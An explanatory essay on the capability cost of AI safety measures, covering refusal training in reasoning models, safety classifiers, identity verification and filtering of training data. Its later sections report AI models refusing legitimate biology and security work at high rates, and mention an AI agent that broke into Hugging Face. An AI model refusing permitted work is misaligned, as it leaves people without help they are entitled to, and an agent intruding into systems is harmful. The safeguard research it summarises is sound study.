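Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a model is trained to refuse harmful questions. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions to hard problems. This training made the model much better at reasoning but less safe. The chat model gave harmful answers to 17% of 1,000 harmful questions, and the reasoning model gave them to 60%.

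Huang and colleagues then trained the reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. In SafeChain, a larger reasoning model wrote a long chain of thought for each request.

| | Harmful answers | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH-500 | Average of the three tests |
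|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| Or SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

After ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight processors, the model almost never gave a harmful answer, but it scored lower on every test than the chat model had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered scores by only 7 points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the chat model. For example, when the researchers asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f", the model reasoned its way to the right word before safety training, but after SafeChain it neither refused nor found the word.

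The team repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points without making the model any safer. It lowered the score of the other model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198.

The exact size of these losses is uncertain. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Its GPQA score again fell to about 35%, but its MATH-500 score fell only to 74%, compared with 49% in the other study. Both studies found a large loss, but its size can evidently vary considerably even with the same model and training examples.

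### Three possible causes

Training a model to refuse may weaken its reasoning by overwriting parameters that reasoning depends on. A model's parameters support many skills at once, and a final round of training on refusals changes whichever parameters make refusals more likely. Nothing in that round rewards the model for staying good at other skills, such as algebra. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this to a problem in machine learning where a network forgets an old task when it learns a new one. They consider it an important source of the alignment tax, but not the only one.

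The safety examples may also differ too much from the model's own way of reasoning. A model trained on refusals that come from another model or a template learns their style as well as the decision to refuse. If it learns to reason in only a few words about a dangerous request, it may start to reason too briefly about an equation.

The last possible cause is a conflict between training steps. Each step follows a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change the parameters to improve some score. If the safety and reasoning gradients point in opposing directions, a step that improves safety weakens reasoning, even when the developer trains for both at once.

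These causes can overlap, since an unfamiliar example may well produce an opposing step. But if badly chosen examples are to blame, a developer can avoid most of the loss in reasoning ability by writing better ones, whereas if safety and reasoning really need opposite changes to the model, better examples won't help much. Each cause also suggests its own remedy, so we can learn something about the causes from how well the remedies work.

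### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar training examples weakened the model's reasoning. They had the model rewrite each chain of thought and each refusal in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites. They kept the original text if the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or if the model commented on the task instead of doing it.

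The experiments used three sets of safety examples: DirectRefusal, R1-ACT and STAR-1. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests. s1.1-32B started at 68.4% on a slightly different set of reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 27.6% of harmful requests.

| Model and safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Share of the loss recovered | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, rewritten |
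|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| 7B, R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 32B, DirectRefusal | 47.0% | 60.1% | 61% | 97.0% | 93.9% |

The wording of the training examples seems to explain most of the damage from DirectRefusal but little of the damage from STAR-1, whose original examples already reason carefully about each request. Even with rewritten examples, the smaller model lost between 9 and 16 points, so wording was not the only cause.

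In a further experiment, the team kept the number of examples at 600 and varied how many they rewrote. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29% with none rewritten to 66% with all rewritten. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the examples themselves. But rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces one repeated sentence with hundreds of different, longer ones, so variety or length could have helped as much as familiarity.

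Some of the apparent loss in reasoning may come from models refusing harmless questions they can still answer. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on fixed templates kept producing the stock phrases. A model that replies to a geometry problem with "I should not answer this question" scores zero on it, but may still be able to solve it.

After training on only ten examples, s1.1-7B gave safe answers to between 88% and 98% of harmful requests, depending on the set. The model could apparently already recognize harmful requests, and the examples mainly taught it to refuse them. However, the ten examples did not teach it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

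The best result came from training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. With the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, safe answers rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, while average reasoning went from 57.8% to 59.2%. The small gain in reasoning could easily be chance, but the model learned to refuse nearly everything harmful with no measurable loss in reasoning, so learning to refuse did not require the 39-point loss it had under ordinary training. Comparing the two wordings under this method would be unfair, because the original wording did not change the safety scores at all, so that training must have barely changed the model.

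### Shielding other skills from the safety update

If overwriting is to blame, developers should be able to reduce the loss by stopping safety training from changing what other skills depend on. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, did this inside each layer of the network. Much of a layer's work is to multiply its inputs by a table of parameters, *W*. The researchers gave the model 1,000 ordinary questions about common sense, mathematics and code, and recorded the inputs, *K*, that each layer received. They then allowed only those changes Δ to the parameters for which Δ*K* is practically zero. The layer's output on ordinary questions is then

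(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK* + Δ*K* ≈ *WK*

which is what it was before. On harmful requests the inputs are different, so the same change can still alter the output.

The method worked well on two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on one safety test and from 41.9% to 19.5% on a harder one. Its mathematics score barely changed, from 74.8% to 75.1%. An earlier method, W-DOOR, made the same model equally safe on the first safety test but halved its mathematics score to 37.2%. The new method's largest loss was on the other model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, whose score for following instructions fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

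Niu and colleagues also compared their method with the usual drift penalty. Without any protection, the model became safe but lost much of its general ability. With the penalty, it kept that ability but lost much of the safety. With the new method it kept both, even though its parameters seemed to move further than in the other two versions. So the loss of ability seems to depend more on the direction in which safety training moves the parameters than on how far they move.

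When the team recorded inputs from 2,000 ordinary questions instead of 500, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe, because safety training had fewer directions it could use without harming that ability. Developers who tried to protect everything a model can do might leave little room for safety training.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues applied a related method to the gradients. They measured which changes would affect the model's performance on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, and removed those changes from every safety training step. They compared the result with two older remedies: mixing general examples into the safety training, and averaging a model's parameters from before and after training, as Hu and colleagues did to restore calibration. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin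 and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax, in 2024. Lin and colleagues found that models trained from human feedback had lost some ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that averaging was the best remedy they tried.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
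| Before safety training | 44.8% | 64.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5% | 51.9% | 72.1% |
| Averaged with the original model | 73.4% | 60.4% | 72.9% |
| Mixed with general examples | 73.2% | 56.9% | 70.9% |
| Conflicting part of each step removed | 97.1% | 64.0% | 70.6% |

Averaging recovered about two-thirds of the lost ability to follow instructions but lost almost half of the safety gain. Removing part of each step recovered nearly all of that ability without losing any safety, but the MMLU score fell further than under ordinary safety training. MMLU tests general knowledge, which the researchers had not chosen to protect. In another test, they protected only helpfulness, and the model still lost much of its accuracy on factual questions. When they protected only truthfulness, accuracy recovered but the model followed instructions less well. Developers who use this method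 therefore need to know in advance which skills matter to their customers.

The new method, which removes part of each training step, also needs more computing. One stage of training took 2 hours and 56 minutes, 61% longer than the 1 hour and 49 minutes for ordinary safety training. Mixing in general examples took just over 4 hours. The new method's extra time applies only to a short stage of training.

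Both experiments support the overwriting explanation. But they used chat models that lost much less capability than Huang's reasoning models did, so they don't show how much of a 30-point loss in reasoning the method would recover.

### Correcting only the steps that do harm

Both teams' methods remove any part of a safety update that affects the protected skills, even parts that would improve them. For example, if a model had only two parameters and its reasoning improved when the second one rose, a safety step of (+3, −2) would harm its reasoning, so it would make sense to cut the step to (+3, 0). But the methods would also cut a step of (+3, +2) to (+3, 0), even though the full step would improve the model's reasoning.

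Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, correct a safety step only when it conflicts with reasoning. They train on safety and reasoning problems together and compare the two gradients, *g*ₛ for safety and *g*ᵣ for reasoning, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If this sum, written *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ, is positive or zero, they leave the safety step alone. If it is negative, they replace *g*ₛ with

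*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

where ‖*g*ᵣ‖ is the length of the reasoning gradient. This removes exactly the part that pulls against reasoning.

The method also relies on "verifiable rewards". A program checks the final answer to math problems and runs the model's code for coding problems. No program can check whether an answer is safe, so GPT-4o graded safety using written guidelines. It scored four things separately: whether the chain of thought assessed the request, whether anything in the response was harmful, whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, and whether the answer offered something useful.

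| Model size (parameters) | Average safety, before and after | Average capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0% → 82.7% | 45.9% → 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.0% → 92.8% | 65.5% → 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 65.8% → 94.3% | 73.4% → 73.8% |

These models became much safer with almost no change in their average capability, but the changes of a point or less in the last column mean little. One of the five capability tests, AIME, has only 30 questions. The 14-billion-parameter model solved one more of them after safety training, and without that extra correct answer its average would have fallen instead of risen. Researchers often overlook this kind of noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

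The average also hides a loss in coding. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The correction protects reasoning as a whole, so it can leave a training step unchanged if the step helps mathematics more than it harms coding. The correction is also exact only for tiny steps, and the small errors left by the larger steps used in training can add up.

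Without the correction for opposing steps, the same model lost a further 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench. Opposing steps therefore explain some of the alignment tax, but apparently little of it when a developer already trains for reasoning and safety together.

### Safety and capability as directions

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a theory of how much capability a developer has to give up for safety. Each layer of a model represents a text as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that the model becomes safer as this point moves in one direction, *v*, and more capable as it moves in another, *c*. The angle between them is α.

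Safety training moves the point by a distance of at most *B*, which stands for the drift that the developer allows. The safety gain, ΔS, is how far the point moves along *v*, and the change in capability, ΔC, is how far it moves along *c*. The most safety that a developer can get for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(*B*² − ΔC²)

This follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The direction *v* has a component cos α along *c* and a component sin α at right angles to it. If the point moves ΔC along *c*, it can move at most √(*B*² − ΔC²) at right angles to *c*. The two movements count towards safety with weights cos α and sin α respectively.

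Suppose the angle is 120°, so that safety and capability partly conflict. A developer who cares only about safety moves the full distance along *v*, which increases safety by *B* and changes capability by *B* cos 120°, a loss of *B*/2. If the developer instead holds capability fixed (ΔC = 0), the safety gain is *B* sin 120°, or about 0.87*B*, which is about 13% smaller.

The theory can also explain why averaging parameters did worse than removing part of each step. A model halfway between the original and the one trained only for safety gains 0.5*B* in safety and loses 0.25*B* in capability. According to the formula, the developer could have gained 0.96*B* in safety for the same loss. But Young points out that the theory's agreement with earlier experiments is not evidence for it, since many other theories would fit them too.

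### Why the sign matters

Young measures the alignment tax with a "tax rate", which for a single capability is cos² α. At 120° it is (−0.5)² = 0.25. At 60° it is 0.5², which is also 0.25. But these two cases have opposite effects on the product:

| Change in capability | Most safety at 120° | Most safety at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5*B* | 1.00*B* | 0.50*B* |
| −0.25*B* | 0.96*B* | 0.71*B* |
| 0 | 0.87*B* | 0.87*B* |
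| +0.25*B* | 0.71*B* | 0.96*B* |
| +0.5*B* | 0.50*B* | 1.00*B* |

At 60°, the update that most improves safety also raises capability by *B*/2, which makes it a quality complement if it takes few resources to carry out. At 120°, the equivalent update lowers capability by the same amount, so it is an alignment tax. The tax rate is the same at both angles because it uses the square of the cosine, which removes the minus sign. A developer who relied on the tax rate might hold capability fixed at 60° to protect it, and would lose 13% of the safety gain and all of the capability gain.

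The same problem affects how Young interprets the extreme cases. At an angle of 0°, his formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so each gain in safety brings an equal gain in capability. Yet he describes 0° as the hard case, in which any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. That case occurs at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. Young includes a result on "negative tax", in which improvements in capability also improve safety, but a developer can't use his tax rate to predict when this will happen.

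Using the plain cosine instead of its square easily fixes this, because the cosine is negative when safety training lowers a skill and positive when it raises one. Young suggests that developers could measure the directions before safety training and predict which skills will suffer most. With the cosine, they could also predict which skills will improve. That would be useful because both happen in practice. Training in good judgment seemed to raise science and coding scores at OpenAI, while refusal training lowered them elsewhere.

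### What the geometry leaves out

The formula describes the best possible update, and real training can do much worse. Using the same model and the same safety examples, Xie and colleagues found losses ranging from 39 points to none, depending on the wording and the training method. If the angle between safety and reasoning is a property of the model, it can't explain that range, so most of the loss must have come from changes to the model that safety didn't require.

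Young acknowledges several other limits. The theory holds only for small changes, since a large one may alter the directions. A model that loses half of its reasoning score has probably changed a lot. The theory also treats safety as one direction or a few. That may be enough for a model that refuses anything mentioning explosives, but perhaps not for one that has to tell a chemistry student's question from a bomb-maker's. Finally, the theory describes averages over many inputs, while an attacker looks for a single input on which the safety training fails.

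The theory also takes the safety direction as given, but a developer can move a model in a direction that doesn't correspond to safety, with little loss of capability. For example, a model rewarded for sounding cautious may sound cautious and still help an attacker.

Young makes an interesting prediction about larger models, which he leaves for others to test. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated features have to overlap slightly. In a space of *d* dimensions, two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/*d*. If *m* capabilities have nothing to do with safety, then

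tax rate ≈ overlap due to the tasks themselves + *m*/*d*

With 40 such capabilities, the last term is 0.01 in a model 4,000 dimensions wide and 0.0025 in one 16,000 wide. Incidental overlap should therefore shrink as models grow, unless the number of capabilities grows equally fast. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves should remain. Young expects such overlap for persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation, and for chemistry, but not for arithmetic or translation.

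Random directions are as likely to be at less than 90° to each other as at more, so incidental overlap should improve some capabilities slightly and harm others slightly. Both effects shrink in a larger model. Such overlap is a poor explanation for Huang's results, where refusal training lowered all three scores by a lot.

### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers outside the large companies can download and retrain them. Leading companies' models are much more capable, and their developers train them differently.

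Huang and colleagues trained the model on refusals alone, in a separate final stage. They call this a simplified version of how companies train models. DeepSeek, for example, reports that it trained R1 for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in the final stage. The experiments with mixed training suggest that combining these goals reduces the damage to reasoning, so a model trained this way probably loses much less than 30 points.

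The small models also started out unusually unsafe. Several of them had learned to reason by imitating the output of larger models, a method called distillation. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Huawei's comparison of 32 models, found that distillation and post-training can systematically weaken a model's safety. A model that gives harmful answers to 60% of harmful questions needs a bigger correction than one that gives them to 5%, which can do more damage to its reasoning.

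The three safest models in the Huawei comparison were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. So a developer can make a model that reasons at length and is relatively safe. But a comparison of finished models can't measure how well each would have reasoned without its safety training.

Sun, Liu and colleagues also applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The model's score on a test of whether its reasoning recognised the real danger in a request rose from 38% to 73%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. That loss is small, and the model is much closer in size to the leading models. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and the refusal training in the other experiments did the most harm to mathematics and science.

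The causes found in small models could operate in a model of any size, since all of these models learn by gradient steps and can forget. The size of the loss is much harder to predict from small models. Even among them, training on the STAR-1 examples lowered the score of s1.1-7B by 17 points in one team's tests and that of a DeepSeek model of the same size by 4 points in another's. To measure how refusal training affects a frontier model's reasoning, its developer would have to train the model twice with equal computing, once with the refusals and once with more ordinary training in their place. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind, but for training in good judgment, which its customers want, rather than for refusals.

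## Blocking dangerous requests and removing dangerous knowledge

Since training a model to refuse can weaken its reasoning, a developer may prefer safeguards that change the model less. The developer can use a second, smaller model to monitor conversations and stop the dangerous ones. It can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training text, so that the model never learns it. Both methods have drawbacks, which mostly affect customers whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

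### How a classifier screens a conversation

A classifier is a model that reads a request, an answer or both and scores how likely they are to be dangerous. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer. If the developer lowers the threshold, the system will block more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples it generated from a written list of rules. Under one rule, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents.

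A classifier uses computing power on every conversation it checks, and it can make users wait. If it checks only finished answers, a user whose answer takes 20 seconds to write sees nothing for 20 seconds. Anthropic's classifiers avoid this by checking the answer in small batches as the model writes it. But a false alarm anywhere in a long answer then cuts off the rest, so false alarms must be very rare.

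### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 in a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, or 53 for each catch. In general,

wrong blocks per catch = *e* × (1 − *p*) / (*c* × *p*)

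where *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *e* is its error rate on harmless requests.

| Dangerous requests per million | Share caught | Error rate on harmless requests | Dangerous requests stopped | Wrong blocks | Wrong blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 53 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 5,000 | 51 |
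| 100 | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 5 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 53 |

Catching more of the dangerous requests hardly changes the ratio, but cutting the error rate to a tenth improves it tenfold. If dangerous requests are also ten times rarer, the ratio goes back to 53.

Whether 53 wrong blocks are too many depends on what the classifier prevents. If each one wastes two minutes, together they waste less than two hours. That much lost time is easy to justify if the classifier stops someone who might make a nerve agent, but hard to justify if it only stops an insulting poem.

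The average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Suppose biologists and security specialists send 0.5% of all requests and receive all the wrong blocks. An error rate of 0.05% across all requests would then mean that 10% of their requests are wrongly blocked.

### How Anthropic reduced the computing cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. But it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

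*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing the system needs. Anthropic first replaced separate checks on the request and the answer with a classifier that reads the two together. This made the system harder to fool but increased the computing it needed by half. They then split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little computing reads everything and passes suspicious conversations to a better one, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't block anybody.

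In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computing.

| System | Computing, compared with the older design | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 hostile test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
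| Two stages | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the last saving. If the first stage costs *a* per conversation, the second costs *b*, and the first passes on a share *s*, then

average cost = *a* + *s* × *b*

In the earlier two-stage system, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses *b* per request, the average was 0.33*b* + 0.10*b* = 0.43*b*. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, for an average of 0.055*b*. That is about an eighth as much, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as running the model.

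The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The 0.38% figure also came from just 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage system without a probe, and the probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did. Anthropic's engineers clearly reduced the computation the system needs and made it more robust, but scientists may not have gained as much as other users.

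### Refusals of ordinary biology

A biologist can learn little about how a system will treat her requests from the share of all traffic it refuses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in matched sets of three, which asked for the same kind of work on different targets. In one set, the user asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein in one request, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in another, and to a bacterial toxin in the third.

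Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, with the highest from Kimi K2.6, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A third of the requests concerned ordinary human proteins, so Kimi must have refused more than 80% of these harmless requests, even if it refused all the others.

To measure how well a model tells the cases apart, the researchers subtracted its refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, had the best score, 0.787, so it can't have refused more than about 21% of the harmless requests. Grok and Kimi both refused all 15 requests in a separate, plainly harmful set, so Kimi didn't need most of its refusals of harmless work to pass that test.

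Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting the dangerous targets. Almost all refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy in much the same way. Weidener and colleagues think this reflects a filter around the models more than case-by-case reasoning by the models.

The benchmark sorts targets by their legal and biological classification, which is a crude guide to what a model should refuse. A protein that sticks to a toxin could become an antidote, so helping with one may be appropriate. The figures for harmless targets are easier to interpret. They matter most in automated research, where one refusal can stop a whole project. If a model refuses 5% of harmless steps at random, about 40% of ten-step projects will not finish.

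### Defenders who need to ask about attacks

People who defend computer systems have to study attacks, so they often ask the same questions as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional hackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests. They refused 34% of requests for help analysing malicious software and 44% of requests for help making a system more secure.

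The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the others. The wording itself caused part of this difference. When the researchers removed the mention of permission from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers often make them falsely.

The problem has continued with newer models. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and finished in hours what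 would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face wrote that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is more critical. Bianco, who works for Cisco Talos, the security research group of a company that sells security products, says the switch delayed the response. Most companies couldn't have switched so quickly, because running AI models isn't their business. He also argues that security teams used to accept refusals because commercial models were much better than open ones, and that this gap has mostly closed.

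If he is right, a classifier drives away the developer's customers and also prevents less harm. Suppose 80% of the people behind the 95 dangerous requests in the earlier example get equally good help from an open model. The classifier then prevents only 19 of them from getting help, and it wrongly blocks 263 harmless requests for each of the 19. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes a similar argument about withholding powerful hacking abilities. The argument applies less where the commercial model can do something dangerous that no open model can.

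### Checking who is asking

Anyone can type "I have permission", so some developers now check that claim outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced such a scheme in February 2026. By April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Customers in the highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests.

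Anthropic's scheme has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
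| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Verifying users can greatly reduce the number of wrong blocks per correct block. If 3,000 of the 5,000 wrong blocks fall on specialists who then verify themselves, and the classifier stops blocking them, the ratio falls from 53 to 21.

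But to get verified, individuals must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic usually keeps their data to look for misuse. Organisations must also secure their accounts, presumably because anyone who stole a verified login would get the extra abilities too.

Some customers find this too much. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security flaws in a product he was working on. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. He objected to the waiting time, the identity check and the data retention, and pointed out that criminals don't have to apply. He finished the work with an open-weight model, according to Cornelißen's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026). Cornelißen notes that this is one person's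 experience, and that Anthropic's own policy allows people to test the security of systems they own. Anthropic therefore lost this work to a competitor by blocking something it didn't want to forbid.

Verified specialists can still run into refusals, which Anthropic acknowledges and says it is trying to reduce. Testers can't plan their work around a tool that answers unpredictably, and InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints that the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

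Developers could also make their rules more consistent by judging requests more by what they ask for and less by how users introduce them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused a request but complied when it had a different introduction. Under the paper's framework, a developer weighs how much an answer would contribute to an attack, and how harmful that attack could be, against how much the answer would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. The developer would still block some legitimate requests, but users could more easily predict which ones.

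### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training text

A classifier works only while the developer controls access to the model. Once people can download a model, they can run it without the classifier or train it to stop refusing. If the model never learned the dangerous material, they have to teach it that material before it can help with a dangerous request.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. They filtered the text in two stages, much as Anthropic later screened conversations. A program first approved any document with fewer than two words from a list that included "pathogen", about 92% of the total. A small language model then decided which of the remaining documents to remove. In the strictest version,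 the researchers skipped the second stage and removed all the remaining documents.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test that asks fairly harmless questions on related topics. The original test was too easy to game, since a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of four answers. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the ordinary model but still better than chance.

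O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension. Some loss within biology would not be surprising, because they deliberately erred toward removing too much text. They also warn that removing so much could have effects that standard tests miss, though they expect engineers can make the filters more precise.

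The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The share should be smaller for larger models, because filtering a given text takes the same amount of computing whatever the model's size. For a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, it would be less than 0.1%. Unlike a classifier, a filter requires no extra computing for each answer.

A developer can't easily correct a mistake in filtering the training data. If a model never learned virology because the filter removed it, the developer has to train the model again or give it the missing material in some other way. By contrast, a developer whose classifier blocks too many vaccine researchers can change the threshold in an afternoon.

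### Removing knowledge after training

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a leading method of this kind, circuit breaking, which trains a small set of added parameters to disrupt the model's internal processing of dangerous topics and leave its processing of other topics unchanged.

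Before further training, the two methods worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better when the model judged each answer separately. Both had similarly small effects on general ability. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, while the filtered models' scores did not change. An ordinary customer that trains a model on its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking without meaning to.

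The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to teach them the missing material, more than ten times as many as models protected only after training. O'Brien and colleagues say this is not a large amount of training, but they think getting enough good material for it could be difficult and expensive.

Filtering has a different weakness. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody includes it in the request or the model finds it online. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such information, and the two methods together generally gave the best protection. The same weakness could be useful when people can't download the model, because the developer could give verified specialists a database of the missing material for their work, while other users had a model that knew little about it.

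Filtering probably suits only some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, and in some earlier experiments, models trained on text without toxic material were easier to misuse. Tice and colleagues' alignment pretraining experiment fits this, because removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples. Hacking skill would probably also be hard to filter out, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing a good program. Removing everything useful to a hacker would make the model bad at programming.

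### Accidental and inherent costs

A developer could avoid some of the capability loss a safeguard causes and still get the same protection. The rest is unavoidable because the safeguard withholds an ability that customers want.

Anthropic's engineers removed about 96% of the computation its first classifiers used while making the system harder to fool, so most of that computation was avoidable. Refusing to help with an ordinary human protein is also avoidable. Hardly any paying customer wants to make a biological weapon, so a perfectly accurate filter against such weapons would lose the developer very little business. It could still hinder vaccine researchers who work on the most dangerous germs, but there are few of them.

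In cybersecurity, blocking dangerous requests unavoidably prevents much more legitimate work. Many companies pay people to attack their own systems, and the long wait for Red Team Access suggests that they want AI models to help. When a tester and a criminal send exactly the same words, even a more accurate classifier has to block both or neither.

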